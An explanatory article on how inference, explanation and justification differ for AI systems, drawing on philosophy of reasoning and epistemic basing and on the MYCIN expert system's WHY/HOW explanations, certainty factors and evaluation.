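# Inference, explanation and justification in AI systems

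## What inference, explanation and justification mean

In artificial intelligence, inference is the process by which a system gets from its input to a conclusion. An explanation is an account of why something is so, whether that is the system's output or the state of the world the output describes. A belief is justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it and is not merely lucky. In computer systems, any of the three can occur without the others, but in people they usually occur together. A doctor who works out a diagnosis can normally tell the patient how she reached it, and what she tells him is normally a good reason to believe it.

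A man photographs a mole on his forearm with a phone application, which returns the word "malignant". When he asks why, he could mean three things.

Someone who asks why a program gave its answer about a mole may want an explanation of the output, and that explanation is about the program. The program may have responded to the mole's ragged border. It may instead have responded to a pen mark beside the mole, because doctors had tended to mark the dangerous moles in the training photographs. Either could be the correct explanation, even if it is unwelcome.

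He may want to know why the mole is malignant. The explanation of that fact involves pigment cells and damaged DNA. The program is not part of it, because the mole would be malignant even if nobody had photographed it.

Or he may want to know why he should believe the conclusion. He is then asking for a reason to believe, which is a consideration that supports the truth of the conclusion, regardless of what produced it. A biopsy confirming that the mole is malignant would be an excellent reason, even though it neither contributed to the program's output nor caused the malignancy.

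Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, draw part of this distinction with an example about rain. If someone believes that it rained last night because she saw wet grass this morning, the wet grass explains her belief but not the rain. The two are easy to confuse in a system that works with probabilities, as their criticism of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors shows. Gärdenfors had proposed, roughly, that X explains E if X is news to the listener and would have made E less surprising, meaning that Pr(E | X) > Pr(E), where the probabilities are those of someone who has not yet learnt E. But suppose a doctor tells Bob that David has a disease, and Bob asks why David has it. A symptom of the disease passes Gärdenfors's test, because learning of the symptom raises the probability of the disease. Bob would not accept the symptom as an answer, though he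 would if he had asked why the doctor believed that David had the disease.

A reason to believe a claim raises its probability. An explanation of why the claim is true has to do more, and for Chajewska and Halpern it has to cite a cause. Explaining why someone holds a belief, or why a program gives an output, does not by itself give a reason to accept that belief or output. If a doctor diagnoses by tossing a coin, the toss explains the doctor's belief but does not support the diagnosis.

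### Two meanings of "inference"

In machine learning, inference just means running a trained model on an input. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how this works in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A neural network consists of layers of connected units, and each connection has a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples until the network does its task well. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses them to compute an output from each input. For the mole program, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score for "malignant". For a language model, the input is a stretch of text, cut into pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for each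 possible next token.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks that language models do not reason, and recommends the word "inference" because it has no psychological connotations. In statistics, inference means generalising from sample data, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. Højer treats a language model as a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over what comes next. Logic can then appear only as a regularity in κ. For example, the rule modus ponens leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". One test is whether the model, given premises x, always gives the right conclusion y a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how far it falls short of the rule. Another is whether rewording x without changing its logic shifts the distribution by no more than some small ε. Training rewards a match with the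 data rather than either of these properties, and any logic the model displays comes from regularities in the data.

That description of training is fair, but the sceptical conclusion does not follow from it. Millière and Buckner call this kind of step the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. One can also measure δ and ε. If both were tiny in all cases, the model would conform to modus ponens as dependably as a careful logician, whatever its makers had trained it to do. *Language and Thought* (2025) disagrees with Højer, arguing that language models regularly make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of domains, in ways that go beyond memorisation. That claim is about performance and Højer's is about mechanism, so they conflict less than they seem to.

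### The taking condition

Philosophers usually use "inference" more narrowly, to mean a thinker's move from premises to a conclusion. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. They combine this with their knowledge that if it rained then the streets are wet, and conclude that the streets are wet, which affects their choice of shoes. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference rather than three thoughts in a row.

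One belief can cause another without the second being inferred from the first. Suppose someone sees a friend, drops her coffee in surprise and notices a stain on her shirt. Her belief that she sees the friend helped to cause her belief about the stain, but she did not infer the stain from the friend. The causal route in this case is indirect, but even direct causation is not enough for inference. In Boghossian's example, a habitual depressive's thought that he is having fun directly and routinely causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he does not infer the second thought from the first.

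Following the logician Gottlob Frege, Boghossian holds that inference in this narrower sense also requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. This requirement is called the taking condition. A thinker can meet it and still infer badly, since she may be wrong about the premises or about whether they support the conclusion. The condition reflects the idea that reasoning is something a person does to find out what follows from what, so a process that merely happens inside her doesn't count.

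Boghossian offers two further considerations in favor of the taking condition. First, a mathematician should worry if her inference is shown not to be deductively valid, while a scientist may not, and the natural way to distinguish them is by how each takes the premises to bear on the conclusion. Second, suppose someone claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, without a proof. The step never leads from truth to falsehood, yet it hardly seems possible to make it as an inference. The taking condition explains why, since no ordinary person could see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof.

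It is hard to say what taking the premises to support the conclusion involves. If it is a belief that they do, it looks too sophisticated for a small boy playing hide-and-seek, who sees a bicycle against a tree and works out that its owner must be hiding elsewhere. If that belief is a further premise, the thinker needs another inference to apply it, and then another, a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Boghossian also considers the idea that a thinker's reasons are those she would cite if asked. He rejects it because a reason must have played some causal role at the time, and citing it later may be very good evidence that it did but cannot make it so. This objection matters a good deal for machines that answer questions about themselves. In the end, Boghossian treats following a rule of inference as something that cannot be analysed further.

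On this account, the mole program infers nothing. One set of numbers causes another, but nothing in the program takes a ragged border to support a diagnosis. Boghossian excludes such automatic processes even when they occur in human minds, and he quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a robot cannot reason if it cannot ask itself whether one proposition supports another. A language model is a harder case because it can write down that question and answer it, but the text alone does not show whether the answer helped produce the conclusion.

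### Inference without taking

Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, concluded that philosophers should drop the taking condition because it is difficult to accommodate. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it is false. A toddler hears the front door and calls out "Dada!", and a dog hears it and fetches a ball. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know except by inference, though neither has any concept of one thing supporting another. Adults make such inferences too, as when a woman goes to bed wondering whether her friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast and wakes up knowing that he will.

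Boghossian can answer that the conclusion simply struck her, as an intuition with a causal history. Smithies has a good reply, which is that her new belief counts as knowledge only if her background beliefs about the forecast and the friend were also knowledge, and that is how a conclusion depends on premises. He adds that taking premises to support a conclusion does not distinguish inference from association. Suppose the depressive believes that his having fun supports the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this belief triggers the gloomy thought by mere association. He meets the condition but has inferred nothing, because the right kind of causal link is missing. Smithies doubts that anyone can define that link in simpler terms.

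On this account, a neural network can infer without representing that its premises support its conclusion. But the premises and conclusion must belong to the system as a whole, as beliefs belong to a person, and it is implausible that an image classifier has any that do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a positive account, which they build from psychology. A transition from one mental state to another is a bare inferential transition when it meets these conditions:

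- Both states are discursive, meaning that they have parts in the way a sentence has words. A sentence has a right way of coming apart, whereas one can cut a picture anywhere.
- A rule built into the system's architecture links the structure of the first state to the structure of the second.
- No other factor intervenes to bring about the transition.

Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will, if nothing goes wrong, go on to think that Bertha is a cow. She does this because of the form of the first thought, regardless of what she knows about cattle. She need not represent the rule she is following or be conscious of using it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. The conclusion q became easier for them to process. When they were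 briefly shown q instead, p did not become easier to process. Mere association between p and q would not predict that difference, since the conditional had mentioned both.

They also give a practical test for telling inference from association, which is whether evidence alone can change it. A person who learns that bananas are really red, and that earlier experience was an elaborate prank, will stop inferring "yellow" from "banana". An association changes only through conditioning. It fades when one item keeps appearing without the other (extinction), or changes when an item is paired with a new and opposite value (counterconditioning).

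*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) applies this test to language models and concludes that if they think at all, they probably only associate. Training a model on more text is a kind of extinction. A toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop putting "furiously" after "sleep" once it has been trained on enough of Wikipedia. Training on human ratings is a kind of counterconditioning. The paper argues that conversation does not give the model reasons either, although it looks as if it does. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, and the paper holds that if the model has beliefs, they are in the weights. On this view, nothing the model is told in conversation becomes a belief, and what it does not believe cannot be its reason for anything.

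The last step is doubtful, though the conclusion may still be right. People reason from a remark they have just heard, before it has entered anything like long-term memory, and Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts alongside standing beliefs. If the temporary activity in a network during a conversation can serve as passing judgements, the network's fixed weights give the conclusion very little support. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt does not look much like associative learning.

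Whether a network makes inferences on the rule-based account therefore depends on its internal structure. Photographs are very unlike sentences, and the mole program very likely makes no inferential transitions in this sense. Gottlieb and colleagues cite some evidence against sentence-like internal structure in language models, but their argument does not depend on it. Cameron Buckner's account is the most permissive, and the one an image classifier is most likely to satisfy. He thinks that the simplest form of inference is a judgement of similarity. His example is a lioness who has learnt that giraffes, normally dangerous, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed, and who recognises the next such occasion.

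### Having a good reason and believing for it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes epistemic justification as the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge. A justified belief can still be false. Physicists of the late 1700s, for example, had every justification for believing Newton's physics, although it is not strictly true. Even a belief that is both justified and true may not be knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified, true belief about the time, but is right only by luck.

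Philosophers distinguish two kinds of justification, which Bondy and Carter describe in *Well-Founded Belief*. A person has propositional justification for a claim if they have good enough reasons for it, whether or not they believe it because of those reasons. They have doxastic justification if they believe the claim because of the good reasons they have. Suppose the man has read and understood a biopsy report that confirms the diagnosis, but gives it no weight and believes that the mole is malignant because his horoscope warned of illness. He has propositional but not doxastic justification, because he doesn't base his belief on the report. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation.

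Being justified in a belief also differs from being able to show it. A nervous witness may have good reasons for her belief but forget them when a lawyer asks. Bondy and Carter stress the reverse case, which they take from the philosopher Keith Korcz. Someone who believes something for bad reasons is pressed to defend it and discovers good reasons that were available to her all along. Her belief may rest on the good reasons from then on, but it did not before she was asked, and her fluent answer is no evidence that it did.

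### The superstitious lawyer

The most disputed case about basing comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who published it in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives it in full. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight gruesome murders, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated but conclusive argument that the client is innocent of that murder, and sees that the argument works. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants the culprit in all eight to have been found. Without the cards, this wish would overpower the argument and he would doubt his client.

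Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and that the argument gives him this knowledge even though it neither produces nor sustains his belief. If Lehrer is right, a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it.

Causal accounts deny this, holding that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains it. The argument gives the lawyer propositional justification, but he lacks doxastic justification because the cards, not the argument, sustain his belief. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman took this view. If he clearly imagined that the cards alone fixed the belief, calling it justified seemed wrong to him.

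Causal accounts still have to say which causes are of the right kind. Kevin McCain proposes a test by intervention. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons if they are direct causes of it and it would survive the removal of every other direct cause while those reasons stayed in place. The lawyer would lose his belief without the cards, even if he kept the argument, so his belief did not rest on the argument. Nobody can run this test cleanly on a person, but researchers can run something like it on a neural network. Millière and Buckner report work in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model's internal activity and found that the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Experiments can therefore show what a model's output depended on, whether or not the model has beliefs.

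On doxastic accounts, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on what the believer thinks of the reason. On Joseph Tolliver's version, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the believer holds that the reason is evidence for the belief and that learning the reason makes the belief more likely to be true. The lawyer easily meets this condition, so on this version his belief rests on the argument, as Lehrer claimed. But the encyclopedia describes a cult member, Ezekiel, whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, as he accepts everything the leader says. Tolliver's version then implies that all his other beliefs, even those about the weather and the price of bread, rest on his belief in God, which would be very odd. Doxastic accounts also have trouble with children, who seem to believe things for reasons without having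 any opinion about what is evidence for what.

Marshall Swain tried to keep both the causal idea and Lehrer's verdict by giving a counterfactual account. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, or would have caused it in the right circumstances. Suppose the cards had not produced the lawyer's belief, but he had still had both the belief and the argument. His wish to see the culprit caught would have blocked the belief, so in that situation he must have lacked the wish. Nothing would then have stopped the argument from producing the belief, so the argument counts as a basis for it.

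Tolliver raised a problem for Swain's account. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period from the length, so her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. If she had still held both beliefs but the measurement had not produced her belief about the length, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, which gets the order wrong. One can try to rule out the reverse calculation, but the account then needs a principled limit on which changes to the student's situation are allowed.

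Korcz accepts both routes, so either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason is enough. Critics complain that this joins two theories without unifying them. According to *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the literature, many philosophers remain unconvinced by Lehrer's case. Bondy and Carter think the lawyer's belief is justified and well-founded but falls short of knowledge for other reasons. Goldman's reaction seems more natural, and it avoids Ezekiel.

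For a listener, however, it matters more that a flaw in the speaker's belief need not carry over to the listener's. Suppose the lawyer presents his argument in court, and a juror follows it, checks it against the evidence and believes in the client's innocence because of it. Her belief rests on a good reason under the causal, doxastic and counterfactual accounts alike, even if she never hears about the cards.

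### Whose justification?

When the speaker is a machine, we can likewise ask whether the system is justified and whether its user is. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack a proper basing relation, like the answer of a student who gets a sum right while ignoring the teacher's explanation. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and denies that these models form beliefs or weigh evidence. If so, they have no beliefs that could be doxastically justified or unjustified.

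People form well-founded beliefs about the temperature by reading thermometers, which have no beliefs of their own. Even if a machine's beliefs were perfectly well founded, a user with no reason to trust it would not be justified in believing its output. Both cases concern the user's justification. *Epistemological Fault Lines* itself warns that the work of evaluation passes from the system to the user and becomes easier to skip.

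Internalists hold that a person's justification depends on what is available to their own mind, such as experiences and evidence they can bring to consciousness. Reliabilists, of whom Goldman is the best known, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields truths, whether or not the believer knows this. If the mole program is right 95 times in 100, and the man believes whatever his phone displays without knowing the success rate, a reliabilist can call his belief justified. An internalist will not, until the man has some reason of his own to trust the program. Most people have forgotten how they learnt that tigers are native to Asia, so internalists have to find a reason that these people still have for believing it. A difficult case for reliabilists is a man who infers Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because his inference preserves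 truth perfectly but still seems unjustified. Reliabilism is also hard to reconcile with the doxastic account of basing, which allows a belief to be justified by an argument that did nothing to cause it. Internalists and reliabilists can agree that the man with the mole program is justified if he has seen good evidence of its success rate and believes the diagnosis because of that rate.

### Four standards for an explanation

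Suppose, finally, that the application adds a line under its verdict: "irregular border". How good an explanation is that? It depends on the standard.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. If the program responded to the pen mark, an explanation that cites the border is unfaithful, even if the border is ragged. One could test this by smoothing the border in the photograph, leaving the pen mark in place, and running the program again.

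An explanation is sound if its stated premises are true and support the conclusion, regardless of how the program works. Here, the border must be irregular, and irregular borders must make malignancy more likely. An explanation can be sound without being faithful, or faithful without being sound. If the lawyer offers his argument as the reason for his belief, the argument is sound but misrepresents how he came to believe it. This is a rationalisation, meaning that the stated reasons support the conclusion but played no part in reaching it. If he admits that he relied on the cards, his explanation is faithful but gives the court no reason to accept his conclusion.

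A sound argument helps only someone who can tell that it is sound. An explanation is checkable if the person who receives it can test it. The man can look at the edge of his mole, but neither he nor anyone else can usefully survey the program's weights, which philosophers call opacity. Much also depends on what the recipient already knows. In an example that Chajewska and Halpern borrow from Gärdenfors, learning that a Mr Johansson worked with asbestos does not explain his lung cancer to someone who does not know what asbestos does. They also cite experiments in which medical students trusted a diagnostic system more when it gave explanations, and were more confident in disagreeing with it when an explanation failed to cover all aspects of the case. The added trust might have been misplaced, but that kind of disagreement is what one hopes to get from an explanation that people can check.

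The track record of a source is the measured frequency with which it is right on a given kind of case. It can support a belief without any explanation, which is how most people rely on thermometers, but only for cases of that kind. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, by exploiting a pattern that happens to accompany the correct answers in its test. A program that learnt to spot pen marks could score very well on photographs from the clinic that drew them. The man took his photograph at home and it had no pen marks, so the clinic's figures would be little evidence that the program was right about it. He would need a faithful explanation of the output to find out whether the program relied on pen marks.

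## MYCIN: explanations read off the program's own rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, which are programs that give specialised advice using knowledge collected from human experts. MYCIN recommended antibiotics for infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work out the likely organisms from whatever the doctor could enter about the patient. It did this by applying written rules and could print the ones it had applied, so nobody needed an experiment to find out what had produced its advice, as they do to find out whether the border or the pen mark produced the mole program's verdict.

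### Rules, goals and certainty factors

Specialists in infectious disease supplied MYCIN's rules, of which there were eventually about 500. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later wrote the best-known analysis of it. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, takes rule 543 as his main example. It has four conditions:

1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
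2. The only evidence available is circumstantial, such as the patient's history.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drug.

If all four hold, there is evidence for three bacteria: *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from a goal. Its top goal was to find the best treatment. This required determining which organisms the treatment should cover, so the program tried about 40 rules relevant to that question, including rule 543. To check the first condition of rule 543, it set a new goal of determining what the infection was and tried every rule with a conclusion about that. The conditions of those rules became further goals. When no rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it.

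The numbers in rule 543 are certainty factors. A certainty factor lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a hypothesis. When two rules support the same hypothesis with positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is X + Y(1 − X). The second rule closes a fraction Y of the gap between X and 1, which represents certainty.

Suppose an adult with bacterial meningitis takes steroids and is an alcoholic. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4. Rule 535, which concerns alcoholics over 17, gives it 0.2. Together they give 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.52.

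This assumes that every condition is certain. When some were not, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the lowest factor among its conditions. If it had concluded that the infection was bacterial with a factor of 0.7, and the other conditions were certain, rule 543 would have contributed 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. MYCIN ignored a rule if the lowest factor among its conditions was below 0.2.

MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted the second total from the first, so a single contrary rule could cancel any amount of support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the builders' retrospective chapter on certainty factors, gives the example of eight or nine rules that together bring a hypothesis to 0.999. One contrary rule of 0.8 then cuts it to 0.199, just under the threshold. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller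 of the two totals, which brought the same case out at 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman shows that one can interpret a certainty factor using the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For supporting evidence, the factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of 1.67 and a factor of 0.2 to a ratio of 1.25. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.08, which corresponds to a factor of 0.52, the same result as MYCIN's formula. A factor of 0.52 is therefore not a probability of 52 per cent. If a doctor initially thought *E. coli* 10 per cent likely, a ratio of 2.08 would raise that to about 19 per cent.

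But one may multiply the ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both among patients who have the organism and among those who do not. Heckerman gives the example of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths seem to be three pieces of evidence until one learns that they all came from the same source. The certainty-factor formula combines the reports in the same way whether or not they share a source. Independence is doubtful even for steroids and alcoholism, since Clancey traces both rules partly to weakened defences against infection. Steroids may add less to the risk of a patient whose defences alcohol has already weakened, and the formula cannot account for this.

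### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's first explanations were a debugging aid. A programmer could type a command to see the current rule in Lisp, the programming language the team used to write MYCIN. The team recalls in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that they then realised the same display, translated into English, would give a doctor a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added another called HOW.

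*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the WHY and HOW commands worked. During a consultation, MYCIN kept a record as a tree. Each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or which condition had failed. WHY went up the tree and printed the rule in use and the goal it served, while HOW went down and printed the rules or answers that had established a condition. The rules used only 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing a description of it.

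Clancey reproduces a consultation about a patient named J. Smith. The program asks whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third brings up rule 543, with its first three conditions marked as established, and gives the goal as finding the organisms that cause the infection. The doctor then answers "no" to the original question. The program concludes that Smith has not received corticosteroids, so rule 543 does not apply. After the consultation, the doctor can ask how the program concluded this, and it cites rule 395 and the doctor's answer. In another consultation, HOW returned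 "You said so", with the number of the question.

This is an explanation of the output, and it is faithful by construction because the rule on the screen is a translation of the rule the program runs. It is also checkable, since a doctor who knows that Smith takes steroids can see that the program has inferred the opposite from a vague question about his defences, and can correct the answer.

The guarantee covers the rules but not the interpreter, which selects and applies them. MYCIN could not read its interpreter's code, so programmers wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built their own understanding of the interpreter into it. A change to the interpreter could therefore have made the explanations wrong. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, also concede that MYCIN's answers accurately described only part of its reasoning.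 An answer usually cited a single rule, and a doctor who wanted the whole argument had to ask for all the rules.

A faithful report can also mislead someone about how strong the evidence is. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most of MYCIN's certainty factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that infect burns. The experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Some factors also reflected the rule writer's doubts about the rule. A doctor who asked WHY saw the correct number next to the words "there is evidence", but could not tell how much of the number came from evidence rather than caution.

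### What the rules left out

MYCIN's builders expected that rules good enough to advise doctors would also be good for teaching students. Clancey tested this by building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised by how little the explanation commands could help a student.

One of the rules forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under 8. Clancey had puzzled over it since 1975, when he understood every word of the rule and still could not see why it was correct. MYCIN could print the rule but contained nothing that supported it. Clancey fills in the missing steps like this:

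tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in the growing bones (chelation) → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

The damage is to the permanent teeth, which turn black, and the rule relies on the reader knowing that people do not want black teeth.

MYCIN's explanation was complete as an explanation of the program's output. The program never reasoned about bones or teeth, so an explanation that included such reasoning would have been unfaithful. But the student wanted to know why tetracycline is bad for young children, which requires an explanation of the medical fact. Without one, the student's only reason to believe the rule was that an expert had supplied it.

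The experts may not have gone through the steps either. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The steps from tetracycline to black teeth are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to repeat them. These doctors are much like people who know that tigers are native to Asia but have forgotten how they learnt it.

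Some rules need no causal explanation. The rule that a male patient is not pregnant only needs a reminder of a familiar fact, and other rules follow from definitions. Clancey points out that explanations of causal rules have no natural stopping point, since one can ask how the drug binds to bone and soon be discussing chemical bonds. In practice, people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already accept, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether the explanation is sound. For example, medical students long learnt that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but the rule it helps students remember is still useful.

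Knowing the reason for a rule also helps a doctor decide when to break it. If a child has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline would treat it, treating the infection matters more than avoiding blackened teeth. Clancey's other example is a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley in California. Cases then appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the valley, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but Clancey thought MYCIN's rules could not diagnose them.

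GUIDON had a similar difficulty with the order of the conditions in a rule. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but it determined what MYCIN did next. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that the program does not ask whether a small child drinks. Other orderings took the program from the general to the specific: first whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. Teachers explain this strategy to students, but MYCIN had no statement of it to print.

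MYCIN tried its rules in order of rule number, which had no medical rationale. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, then alcoholism and later burns, because these belonged to rules 511, 535 and 578. A student watching the program could easily have mistaken this order for the way an expert thinks. Clancey later rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, with its strategy written as separate, general rules, such as one for considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones. He needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what those rules were for.

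### Judging the advice without the explanations

None of this shows that MYCIN gave bad advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the advice on ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. The researchers gave the same written summary of each case to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Their prescriptions and the treatment the patient had actually received made ten prescriptions per case.

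Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
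|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, far too small to show that the program was better. But the result is good evidence that it chose drugs for difficult cases of meningitis about as well as specialists did. The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they were less selective than MYCIN and tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

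Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample, but they report that tests on several hundred others also confirmed the program's competence. The ten were chosen to be varied and difficult, so the percentages don't indicate how well the program would do on ordinary admissions.

The evaluators saw only MYCIN's prescriptions, not its rules, certainty factors or answers to WHY, so their ratings would have been the same if it had been unable to explain anything. A doctor who knows of the study therefore has a reason to accept MYCIN's advice on a similar case based on its track record. The builders also relied on that record. They knew of the theoretical objections to certainty factors but kept them largely because the program's decisions were so good.

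Doctors nevertheless wanted explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey of 200 physicians that found good explanations to be the most important requirement for such a program. The chapter points out that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice. WHY could also show a doctor that the program had something wrong about her patient, which an average over ten other patients could not show.

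### Two remedies

One way to provide the reasons that MYCIN's rules left out was to store them while building the program. William Swartout did this for a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. As Wallis and Shortliffe describe it, the expert gave information to a "writer" program, which built the advising program and recorded its decisions as it did so. Explanations drew on this record, a set of medical principles and a model of the field. If a user asked about a step in the advising program, the answer could include the principle that had led the writer program to put it there.

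Swartout and his colleagues extended the idea in the Explainable Expert Systems project. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put fidelity first on the project's list of requirements, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. The text therefore has to come from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. If a programmer writes it in advance, nobody can guarantee that it will still fit when the program changes.

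One of the project's systems gave advice on improving Lisp programs. In Moore and Paris's example, it recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. It explains that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable", and it defines that term because its record of the user suggests she hasn't seen it before. The two commands differ in many ways, and the system mentions this difference because it is relevant to making the code easier to maintain. This gives the user a reason for the change that she can check in a Lisp manual.

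An explanation can accurately report a system's stored reasons and still be false. If an expert had told such a system that bacteria eat glucose, and the system had derived a rule from that, it would have repeated the error in its explanation. The approach also took a lot of work, and Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers were slow to adopt it because they had to set out abstract knowledge that seemed unnecessary for getting the right answers.

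Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, instead separated the explanation from the reasoning. Their system, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. After the expert system reached a conclusion, a separate process used its own knowledge of the field to build a path from the data to that conclusion. Wick and Thompson argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which the second process constructed.

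Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends this by comparison with human experts, who do not remember every step they took to solve a problem. When someone asks, they fill the gaps with, for example, textbook knowledge. He suggests that this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations so good. If the program's own method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can describe a simpler one.

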